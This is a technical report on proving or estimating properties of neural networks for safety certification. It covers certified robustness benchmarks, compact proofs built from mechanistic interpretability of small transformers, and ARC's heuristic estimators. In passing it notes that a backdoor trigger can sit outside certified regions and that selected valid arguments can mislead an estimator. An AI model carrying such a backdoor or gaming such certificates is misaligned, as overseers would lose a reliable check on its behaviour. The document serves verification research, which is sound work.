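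Ladner and colleagues include results for CIFAR-10 networks that the benchmark's proposer calls state of the art. At ε = 2/255, one of these networks labeled 83.54% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.04%. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If it found counterexamples for the rest, the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network may well be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy, which depends partly on how easy a network is to verify.

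At ε = 8/255, the best certified accuracy among these networks was 35.49%, and that network's ordinary accuracy had fallen to 57.19%. Methods that limit how fast a network's output can change have produced higher figures at this radius, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

### What lies outside the certified region

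A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A proof at ε = 2/255 covers a box around one image that is at most 4/255 wide in each of them, or at most about one part in 10⁵⁵⁴³ of the space of possible images. This fraction exaggerates the problem because most of that space is meaningless noise, but a backdoor needs only one pattern outside the boxes. A bright patch in one corner, like the sticker on the stop sign, falls outside them, so a network that misclassifies every image with such a patch could still have a high certified accuracy on clean images.

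Some proofs cover a network's whole input range, not only the area near one input. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns safety conditions for control systems throughout a bounded state space, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of its problems in 2025. But these systems have only two to six input variables.

The property also needs a formal statement. The competition's closest benchmark to honesty is safeNLP, part of which concerns questions such as "are you a robot?", to which European law requires a truthful answer. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The proposers drew a box around the encodings of several rewordings of each sentence, and the tools had to determine whether the network labels every point in the box correctly. Across this dataset and a medical one, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 claims, proving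 418 and refuting 662. The proofs do not cover rewordings that fall outside the boxes, the language model that produces the encodings, or the chatbot's reply. Proving that the reply is honest would require a definition of honesty in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, which verifiers do not have.

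## Turning an understanding of a network into a proof about all its inputs

Robustness proofs cover small boxes around particular inputs. Gross and colleagues set out to prove something about all of a network's inputs without running the network on every one. They used mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out how a trained network computes its answers.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare each proof with the actual results. Each network started from a different random starting point and trained on 384,000 random examples, less than 2.5% of the inputs. The networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992. The researchers chose such a simple task because formal reasoning takes a lot of computation, and nobody has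 verified any software comparable to a large language model.

### How the networks find the largest number

Each network is a very small transformer, the architecture behind language models. It has one layer with a single attention head. The head gives each of the four numbers a weight and adds their weighted contributions to the scores of the 64 possible answers. The last number also affects the scores through a direct path that skips the head. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

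Gross and colleagues found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The weight depends little on the number's position or on the last number in the sequence. The head then copies the numbers it has weighted. At full weight, a number adds about 21.7 points more to its own score than to the average other score. The direct path has a much smaller effect, typically about 2.5 points.

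We can use these averages to work out two examples by hand. In (10, 5, 40, 39), the 40 gets about 77% of the weight and the 39 about 23%, so the score for 40 leads the score for 39 by about 12 points, which the direct path is unlikely to overturn. In (39, 39, 40, 39), the three 39s together get 47% of the weight, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5 points and the direct path might overturn it.

### A theorem and a computation

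The claim to prove is that a network's accuracy, averaged over all inputs, is at least some number b. The proof has two parts. One is a computation C that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem that, for every network M′ with this architecture,

$$C(M') \le \text{accuracy}(M').$$

Gross and colleagues prove the theorem once, by hand, then run C on a particular network M and take b = C(M). The full proof is the theorem and a record of the run. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so they measure length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

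At one extreme, C can return 0 for every network, which takes no work and proves nothing useful. At the other, it can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Any C in between has to skip some of this work without ever overstating the accuracy.

Gross and colleagues do this by *pessimal ablation*. Ablating part of a network means removing it or replacing its output, which interpretability researchers often do to test an explanation. For example, when Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, which suggests that position hardly matters. A pessimal ablation replaces the unexplained part with the values that would do the most harm. If the network's answer is still right, it is also right with the actual values, so nobody has to compute those values for each input. The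 resulting bound holds even if the explanation is mistaken, though it may be lower.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The first saving comes from the arithmetic of attention. Take a sequence with largest number m, and let j be a wrong answer. If we ignore position, the lead of m over j is

$$\text{lead} = \frac{\sum_i w(t_i)\,c(t_i)}{\sum_i w(t_i)} + d,$$

where w(t) is the weight of the number t before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, c(t) is how far t favors m over j, and d is the effect of the direct path. Only the sign of the lead matters, so we can multiply by the total weight, which is positive. This leaves a sum with one term per number, w(t)(c(t) + d). In the sequence (10, 25, 40, 5), the terms for 10 and 25 add up to the average of two 10 terms and two 25 terms. So if the network gets both (10, 10, 40, 5) and (25, 25, 40, 5) right, it must also get (10, 25, 40, 5) right.

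Gross and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, assuming the worst order of the numbers to account for the small effect of position. C then only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so they call this the cubic proof. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 0.953 using about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running every input would take.

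The bound is below the true accuracy partly because one failure counts against many sequences. If a network gets (39, 39, 40, 39) wrong, the theorem cannot certify (39, 10, 40, 39), even though 40 typically scores almost 6 points higher than any other answer on the second sequence.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it relies more on how the network works. A number five below the maximum gets only about 0.2% as much weight as the maximum. C can therefore use a worst-case bound on what such small numbers contribute and lose little accuracy. It also replaces the effect of the direct path with its worst value over all possible last numbers, to avoid checking every pairing of the largest number with the last. This reduces the work to about 2²¹ operations but lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 0.702, partly because C counts a sequence as wrong if a different number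 is too close to the maximum. A different number is within five of the maximum in 28% of sequences, so counting all of those as wrong would limit the bound to 72%.

Even the sub-cubic proof's guarantee of 0.702 depends on how it combines worst cases. Suppose f = 10y and g = −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is z, which is never below −0.1. But minimizing f and g separately gives 0 and −10.1, for a bound of −10.1, because the two minima use different values of y. Interval arithmetic had the same problem with the two-neuron network. The proof avoids this by moving the average of g over z, which is −10y, from g into f before minimizing. The first part is then always 0, the second is z, and the bound is −0.1. Without this step, the proof guarantees only 0.349.

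Some strategies also simplify the table of attention strengths, which has 64 × 64 entries, one for each pair of a last number and a number that the head might weight. Because the last number hardly matters, a single list of 64 values reproduces the table almost exactly, and only the leftover error needs a bound. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, and the table below gives average results over the 151 networks for some of them.

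| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 2²² | 0.675 |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2²² | 0.284 |
| Quadratic for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 |
| Simplified direct path, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

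The last bound amounts to about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million. Some of the more compressed strategies also save no work at this size, only with larger vocabularies. None of the strategies has a shortcut for the copying step. Gross and colleagues could not fully explain how the head copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions, so they had to multiply out the matrices.

Proofs save much more computation when the inputs are longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on sequences of five, ten and twenty numbers. There are roughly 10³⁶ sequences of twenty, and running them all would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The true figure, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

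The cubic proof still leaves plenty of room for a backdoor. With four numbers, it fails to certify about 790,000 sequences, and the network could do anything on those. Because C certifies groups of sequences separately, one could check the rest by running the network on them. With twenty numbers, more than 10³⁵ sequences remain uncertified, which is too many to run. Certifying groups separately also means that the same results give a bound for any other distribution over the valid inputs. The choice of D therefore matters less than it does for a test, though the bound may be poor if D favors the uncertified groups.

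### Why small errors ruin the bound

The shorter proofs rely on approximations that are often very accurate, but a proof must allow for the worst case, where many small errors can add up to far more than they typically do, as an earlier example showed. The proof can still succeed if the network scores the correct answer far enough above the others.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 point, and ten thousand leftover terms each raise or lower that lead by 0.001. In the worst case they lower it by 10, so a proof that uses only their size fails. A heuristic estimate that assumes their signs are random and independent succeeds easily. Under that assumption, their total has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the lead is ten standard deviations and the chance that the terms overturn the answer is below 10⁻²¹.

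But the estimate depends on the presumption of independence. If every pair of terms has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 \times (1 + 9{,}999\rho).$$

A correlation of about 0.01 is enough to raise the standard deviation from 0.1 to 1. If the total follows a bell curve, the errors then overturn the answer on about one input in six. Detecting such a small correlation in any one pair would take tens of thousands of samples, but measuring the total would quickly reveal the problem. The proof is loose because it allows for correlations this strong and much stronger, while the estimate is calculated as if there were none.

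A proof could do better if we could show that the terms are uncorrelated. The variance of the total would then be 0.01, and Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, would guarantee that the errors change the answer on at most 1% of inputs. But there are about 50 million pairs of terms, and each correlation is an average over all inputs. Checking them one by one could take more work than running the network on every input, which the proof was supposed to avoid.

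Errors can also compound when one calculation feeds into the next. Suppose a list of 32 errors, each of size 1, passes through four 32-by-32 matrices whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1. In the worst case, each matrix makes the errors 3.2 times larger, so the bound on their final size is about 105. If the signs are random, each matrix multiplies their typical size by √32 × 0.1, or about 0.57, so they end up at about 0.1.

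Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention table, which is a product of four matrices. Simplifying the product introduces little error. Simplifying the four matrices first would save work, but the worst-case error bound is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guaranteed accuracy becomes trivial. They call this compounding structureless noise, and they suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

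### Proofs about addition and permutations

The networks that pick the largest number have no ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that do have them. These networks add two numbers modulo 59, meaning that they output the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Earlier researchers had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but had not explained how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

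Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron has an angle φ, and the angles are roughly evenly spaced around a circle, so the neurons act like the narrow rectangles that people draw under a curve to estimate its area. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c, and each of a few frequencies k (multiples of 2π/59), the area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

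This is largest when c is the correct answer, which therefore gets the highest score.

The network has 512 neurons, so its sum differs slightly from the true integral. Yip and colleagues bound the difference for the nonlinear part of the calculation, using the fact that the slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2. Computing the bound takes one pass over the neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c. In the main network, it limits the error to between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error is 3% to 5%, so the bound is ten to sixteen times the actual error. It also covers only the error in the neurons' calculation, not how often the network adds correctly.

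Most of the looseness in the bound comes from ignoring cancellation between errors. For example, a rectangle of height 1/2 and width 1 has the same area as the region under the line y = x between 0 and 1, because it is too high on the left and too low on the right by equal amounts. A bound that adds up the absolute sizes of these gaps still allows an error of 1/4. Yip and colleagues know that neighboring errors in the network partly cancel, but don't know how to compute the effect efficiently.

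They repeated the analysis on other networks. In 100 of 151, every neuron except those with a mainly constant signal had the same main input and output frequency. In those networks, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The median bound for these frequencies was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound that doesn't use the integral.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a stronger result, that three idealized network designs for modular addition almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. But the neurons in these designs have independent random phases by definition. The weights of a trained network aren't chosen that way, so certifying a trained network would also require a bound on how far it differs from the idealized design.

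In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) bounded a difference of this kind for networks that combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier groups of researchers had proposed conflicting explanations of these networks. One, the coset explanation, says that each neuron responds identically to certain families of permutations. Wu and colleagues found further structure in the weights that accounted for what both groups had seen.

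The verifier receives the explanation as *advice*, which is extra information given to a verifier or an estimator. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, one run gives this network's margin on every pair. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones, and counts a pair as correct if the margin exceeds that bound. The proof is sound even if the advice is false, because the idealized network then differs more from the real one and the verifier proves a lower accuracy.

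The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 trained networks, and close to 0% for most of the others. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input pair. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their explanation. Some of these lacked combinations of neurons that the explanation requires. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. Earlier researchers had tested the coset explanation by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. That test was less informative, because Wu and colleagues saw effects in the same direction when they made the same alterations to a network that the coset explanation could not describe.

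### What a loose bound is evidence of

Gross and colleagues argue that "the challenges in proofs are in fact challenges in understanding networks". On their view, a loose bound measures how much researchers have yet to understand. Their results give this some support. Among proofs of the same type, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention tables were closest to a single list. Across different types of proof, however, those that use the most understanding tend to give looser bounds, because they also compress the network most, and compression usually loses information. The permutation networks are better evidence for their view, since finding new structure raised the guarantee from 0% to at least 95% for 45 of them.

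ARC thinks the problem would remain even if researchers found all the structure in a network, because they would still have to prove that there was no more. In one of its examples, a neuron in an image network detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. Researchers normally accept the first neuron as an explanation of the second, but to prove it, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. For the networks that pick the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The estimate comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proof does.

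The addition networks don't clearly support either view. Yip and colleagues know what the neurons compute, but their bound is still at least ten times too high. They attribute this to an incomplete understanding of numerical integration, which fits the first view. But they lack an efficient proof that errors cancel, and ARC expects such proofs to be unavailable for large networks. Gross and colleagues partly agree with ARC, since they suspect there is often no short explanation for why errors don't compound.

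A loose bound doesn't by itself show that an explanation is wrong, because the proof may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a trivial bound as only weak evidence against one. For example, the coset explanation identifies real patterns in the weights, but the guarantee it yields is 0%.

All of these networks have a single layer of attention or neurons, and errors can compound more in deeper ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, favor compact proofs for judging explanations, but call scaling them to much larger models an open problem. One difficulty is the noise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross about fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation.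 If further training could shrink the unexplained errors, even a worst-case bound might be small enough to be useful. The certificate would then apply to the fine-tuned network, so developers would have to deploy that one, and would want to know how much the extra training had reduced performance.

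## Making and revising a heuristic estimate

Mathematicians made heuristic estimates long before anyone applied them to neural networks. A standard example is counting twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 where x and x + 2 are both prime. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can easily estimate how many there are up to a given size. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, as with the consecutive primes discussed earlier, the probability that both hold is about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over every x below 100 million gives an estimate of about 333,500 pairs.

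The next step is to look for reasons why the two events might be related. The most important one, as Christiano and colleagues explain, is that if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only if x leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3. This lowers the estimate by a quarter. In general, each prime p above 2 multiplies the estimate by

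$$\frac{1 - 2/p}{(1 - 1/p)^2},$$

which gets close to 1 as p grows. All the corrections together multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, for a total of about 440,400 pairs. The actual number is 440,312.

Some revisions are far more drastic, as with the question of whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. If being a cube and being a sum of two cubes are independent, the expected number of solutions grows without limit as larger numbers are included, though very slowly, so a solution exists with probability 1. But an algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0.

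### What an estimator should do

In these examples, mathematicians used their judgment to decide which considerations mattered and how to combine them. For a heuristic estimate to serve as a certificate, a procedure must be able to combine them. This procedure, called an estimator, takes a formal expression for a quantity Y and a set Π of heuristic explanations, or arguments, and returns a number, written G(Y | Π).

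Like a proof checker, an estimator needs someone else to supply the arguments. But a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, whereas an estimator always returns a best guess, even if the set of arguments Π is empty. An estimator also has to accept several arguments at once. A single proof settles a question, but if one person finds a reason to raise an estimate and another finds a reason to lower it, the estimator has to account for both.

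*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Another, showing that the second digit is 4, brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

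In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that an estimator should have. Two of them make estimates behave like averages. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and estimates should be linear:

$$G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi).$$

Without the rule about constants, an estimator could return 0 for everything. An estimator that isn't linear can give estimates that contradict each other. For example, suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint of the best proven bounds, and let A and B be quantities that equal 0 or 1 but are too complicated to prove anything else about. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. But the estimator returns 1/2 for each, so its estimates add up to 2.

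The estimator should also respect proofs. If someone proves that X is at least 0, there should be a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments people add. Repeating or reordering the arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should adding an argument that is irrelevant to X. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY should be the product of the estimates of X and Y, which is called the presumption of independence. The requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related.

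Christiano and colleagues chose not to require every valid argument to improve the estimate. For the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, their default estimate of the chance that any solution exists is 2.8%. Checking the case a = 6 and finding no solution lowers it to 2.3%. Allowing for any multiple of a solution also being a solution lowers it to 1.4%. It then rises to 1.7% because of how fourth powers are spread out, and to 2.2% because of the remainders they leave when divided by 5. The equation has no solutions, so the last two corrections made the estimate worse even though both were valid. Checking more cases soon lowers the chance to about 0.01%, but someone could still mislead by selecting valid arguments that make an estimate worse.

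They also proposed a test for any candidate estimator. Take a quantity X whose heuristic value μ mathematicians would be amazed to see overturned, such as the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶. There should be an argument π for which

$$G(X \mid \Pi) \approx \mu \quad \text{for every set } \Pi \text{ that contains } \pi,$$

even if the rest of Π is misleading. An estimator could pass by having the answers written into it, so they planned to keep a private collection of test problems.

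### Pushing averages through a network

For a network, the quantity being estimated is usually the average output over some distribution of inputs. The activations of each layer (the outputs of its neurons) also have a distribution, but in a large network it is too complicated to write down. An estimator can instead summarize each layer's distribution with a few statistics and use them to calculate the statistics of the next layer, until it reaches the output.

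A network with three neurons shows how this works. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, and take

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

Since h₁ + h₂ is always |x|, we can work out the true mean output, which is about 0.167. Nobody would spot this identity in a larger network, so suppose we have to estimate the mean layer by layer.

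Mean propagation tracks only the mean of each neuron. It is exact for sums, but it treats the mean of a product as the product of the means, so it estimates the mean of x² as 0 instead of 1. Its estimate for the three neurons is also wrong, because it replaces x with its mean of 0, which makes h₁ and h₂ equal to 0 and the output ReLU(−1) = 0.

The estimate improves if we track variances too, because the mean output of a ReLU depends on how widely its input varies. If the input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean output is

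$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. This gives h₁ and h₂ a mean of 0.399 each, and a similar calculation gives each a variance of 0.341. The input to the last neuron therefore has mean 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202. If we presume that h₁ and h₂ are independent, its variance is 0.682, and the formula puts the mean output at 0.238.

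But h₁ and h₂ are not independent, because one of them is always 0. Covariance propagation takes this into account by tracking the covariance of every pair of neurons. Suppose that a layer has mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, and that the network multiplies its activations by a weight matrix W and adds constants b. The new mean and covariance are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \Sigma' = W \Sigma W^{\mathsf T}.$$

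This step is exact. The difficulty is the activation function, which can turn a normal distribution into something else. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a formula from earlier work that holds when the inputs Z₁, Z₂ and so on are jointly normal. For an activation function f,

$$\mathrm{Cov}[f(Z_i), f(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, c_k(i)\, c_k(j)\, \mathrm{Cov}[Z_i, Z_j]^k.$$

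The numbers c_k are called Hermite coefficients, and c₁ is the average slope of f. A ReLU whose input has mean 0 is active half the time, so its average slope is 1/2. If two such neurons have inputs with variance 1 and covariance 0.1, the first term of the sum is 0.025 and the second is only about 0.0008, so a couple of terms are enough. In a wide network with random weights, most covariances between different neurons are small, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider.

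In the three-neuron network, the inputs x and −x have a covariance of −1, the largest possible magnitude, so the formula needs many terms. Its first term is −0.25 and the full sum is −0.159. Using the full sum lowers the estimated variance of the last neuron's input from 0.682 to 0.363, and the estimated mean output from 0.238 to 0.153.

### What cumulants add

The estimate is still about 8% too low, because the calculation treats |x| − 1 as normal when its distribution is lopsided. *Cumulants* measure departures of this kind. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. If X, Y and Z have means a, b and c, their third-order cumulant is

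$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(X-a)(Y-b)(Z-c)\big],$$

which is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances don't account for. In a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third order up is zero. Treating a layer as normal therefore extends the presumption of independence from pairs of neurons to larger groups: by default, there are no three-way relationships until someone points one out. In the example, the input to the last neuron has a third cumulant of 0.218. The simplest correction for it adds 0.013 to the estimate, making it 0.165.

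Some dependencies between variables do not appear in their covariances. Let X and Y be independent coin flips worth 1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Every pair of these variables is independent, so all the covariances are zero, and covariance propagation would estimate the mean of XYZ as 0. But XYZ is always 1, and the third cumulant of X, Y and Z is also 1.

Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has a million entries in its covariance matrix and a billion third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues store the third and higher orders in a compressed form, which saves a factor of roughly the network's width. They calculate variances separately because truncating the covariance formula works badly when the two neurons are the same. For wide networks with random weights, their method is more efficient than sampling.

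An estimator can't track every possible group of neurons in a large network, so it needs guidance on which ones matter. In the 2022 version of cumulant propagation, a heuristic explanation is a list of groups whose cumulants are worth tracking. The estimator sets all other cumulants to zero. It combines explanations by merging their lists, so order and repetition make no difference. For the three-neuron network, an explanation that lists just the pair h₁ and h₂ changes the estimate from 0.238 to 0.153.

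According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has all of the properties they wanted except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The list includes the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z, both 0.9, but leaves out X and Z. The estimator sets the missing covariance to 0 and calculates

$$\mathbb{E}[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2,$$

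although a square cannot have a negative average. In the same way, the method can give probabilities below 0 or above 1, which would be an embarrassing result in a safety certificate.

One could round −1.2 up to 0, but this discards the information that went into the estimate, and simple versions of the fix break linearity. A better default is to guess that X and Z are related only through Y. Their covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average square is 0.42. Tracking the covariance of every pair also avoids the problem. The same problem returns with higher cumulants, and in 2022 Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to fix it without an exponential increase in computation.

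### What "mechanistic" rules out

A program that ignored the heuristic arguments it was given, ran the network on random inputs and averaged the results would also meet the 2022 definition of an estimator. ARC rules this out by forbidding estimators to assume that unseen cases resemble those already run. ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows this rule and is deduced from the network's weights.

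Winer, the ARC researcher, explains the difference with a counting problem. Let λ(i) be 1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors separately. So λ(6) = 1, because 6 = 2 × 3, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the first 2³⁰ numbers, or about a billion, after calculating it for only m of them. If T is the total over the m numbers, then

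$$\text{sampling estimate} = \frac{T}{m}, \qquad \text{mechanistic estimate} = \frac{T}{2^{30}}.$$

The sampling estimate is based on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that λ is as likely to be 1 as −1 and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so each unchecked number contributes 0 regardless of the results for the checked ones. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers have an even number of prime factors, T is 40, the sampling estimate is 0.04, and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004.

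Whether the mechanistic estimate is better than sampling depends on whether its presumptions are right. If λ behaves like a series of fair coin flips, its true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. A sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times more. But if 52% of all the numbers had an even number of prime factors, sampling would reveal this as m grew, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone had checked a large share of the billion numbers or found a reason for the imbalance.

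Mathematicians have proved that λ is 1 about half the time. The presumption about different numbers is unproved, though Winer notes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about the primes. He claims that if the presumption is false, there is a heuristic explanation that would correct the estimate. He doesn't claim that anyone will ever prove the presumption.

A mechanistic estimator may use randomness. It could randomly choose which m numbers to check, as long as it still divided by 2³⁰. Removing randomness doesn't make an estimate mechanistic, either. Christiano and colleagues point out that a sampler could pick its inputs with a fixed formula whose results only look random, and we would learn no more about why the network behaves as it does. Sampling also gives the same answer when someone scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can understand it, which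 suggests that the answer doesn't depend on understanding the program.

The rule also applies to samples drawn from a calculated distribution. Suppose an analyst uses the weights to calculate a distribution for the activations of layer 4, draws 100 samples from it, and finds that two later neurons are correlated on those samples. Concluding that the neurons are correlated in general would not be mechanistic, even though the analyst never ran the network on a real input.

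"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Winer admits that ARC has no clear one, and Christiano and colleagues couldn't formalize the related distinction between deductive and inductive estimates. Winer describes a mechanistic method as one that breaks a network into pieces that are too simple to be dangerous on their own and can't combine to produce a bad outcome. Studying one neuron at a time would meet only the first condition, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact. For now, people have to decide case by case whether an estimator is mechanistic. That may be fine for research, but it is a problem if an outside party has to check a certificate.

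### The search for unpredictable errors

A stronger set of formal properties might narrow down what a good estimator looks like. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues started from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it already has show that its next estimate will probably be higher, then its current estimate should already be higher. One way to write this is

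$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi') \quad \text{whenever } \Pi' \subseteq \Pi.$$

They call this property iterated estimation. In the example with square roots, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5. Asked at that point to guess what its estimate will be after the second digit, the estimator should answer 90.5, although the estimate will in fact turn out to be 90. A related property, error orthogonality, says that the estimator's error should not be predictable from its estimate of any other quantity X. For any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

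$$G\big((Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \,\big|\, \Pi_2\big) = 0.$$

Both properties are hard to use because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing expressions of this form and returning the required answer, so satisfying it is not evidence that the estimator's other estimates are good. Also, someone who doesn't know the estimator's code can't use the properties to work out what it should return for a simple quantity.

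Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an ordinary average over a known distribution of problems. They call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(Y))\,X] = 0,$$

so that X is no help in predicting the error. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal numbers. The estimate 3c₂ has an average error of zero, but it isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because adding 2c₁ would improve it. Linear regression always produces an estimate that is accurate with respect to the predictors it uses, so the remaining question was whether an estimator could find the regression weights quickly and whether the results would make sense.

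They tested this first on the average product of jointly normal variables with mean zero, which captures the main difficulty in estimating the output of a circuit that adds and multiplies. For four variables,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4] = \sigma_{12}\sigma_{34} + \sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} + \sigma_{14}\sigma_{23},$$

where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ. There is one term for each way to divide the variables into pairs. Twenty variables have about 655 million pairings, so a natural argument is the total over some subset that is easy to add up. Combining two such arguments accurately requires knowing how much the two subsets overlap. Christiano and colleagues proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. They suspect that nonlinear estimators are no easier, but they left open whether an approximately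 accurate one would be.

Their other test was the permanent of a matrix, which adds up the products of all possible choices of one entry from each row and column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Three arguments based on the presumption of independence give the estimates

$$R = \frac{(a+b)(c+d)}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{(a+c)(b+d)}{2}, \qquad M = \frac{(a+b+c+d)^2}{8},$$

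which use the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole matrix. Here the regression is easy. If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, it gives 0.8(R + C) − 0.4M. But take the matrix with a = 1 and zeros elsewhere. Then R and C are 0 and M is 1/8, so the estimate is −0.05, even though a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

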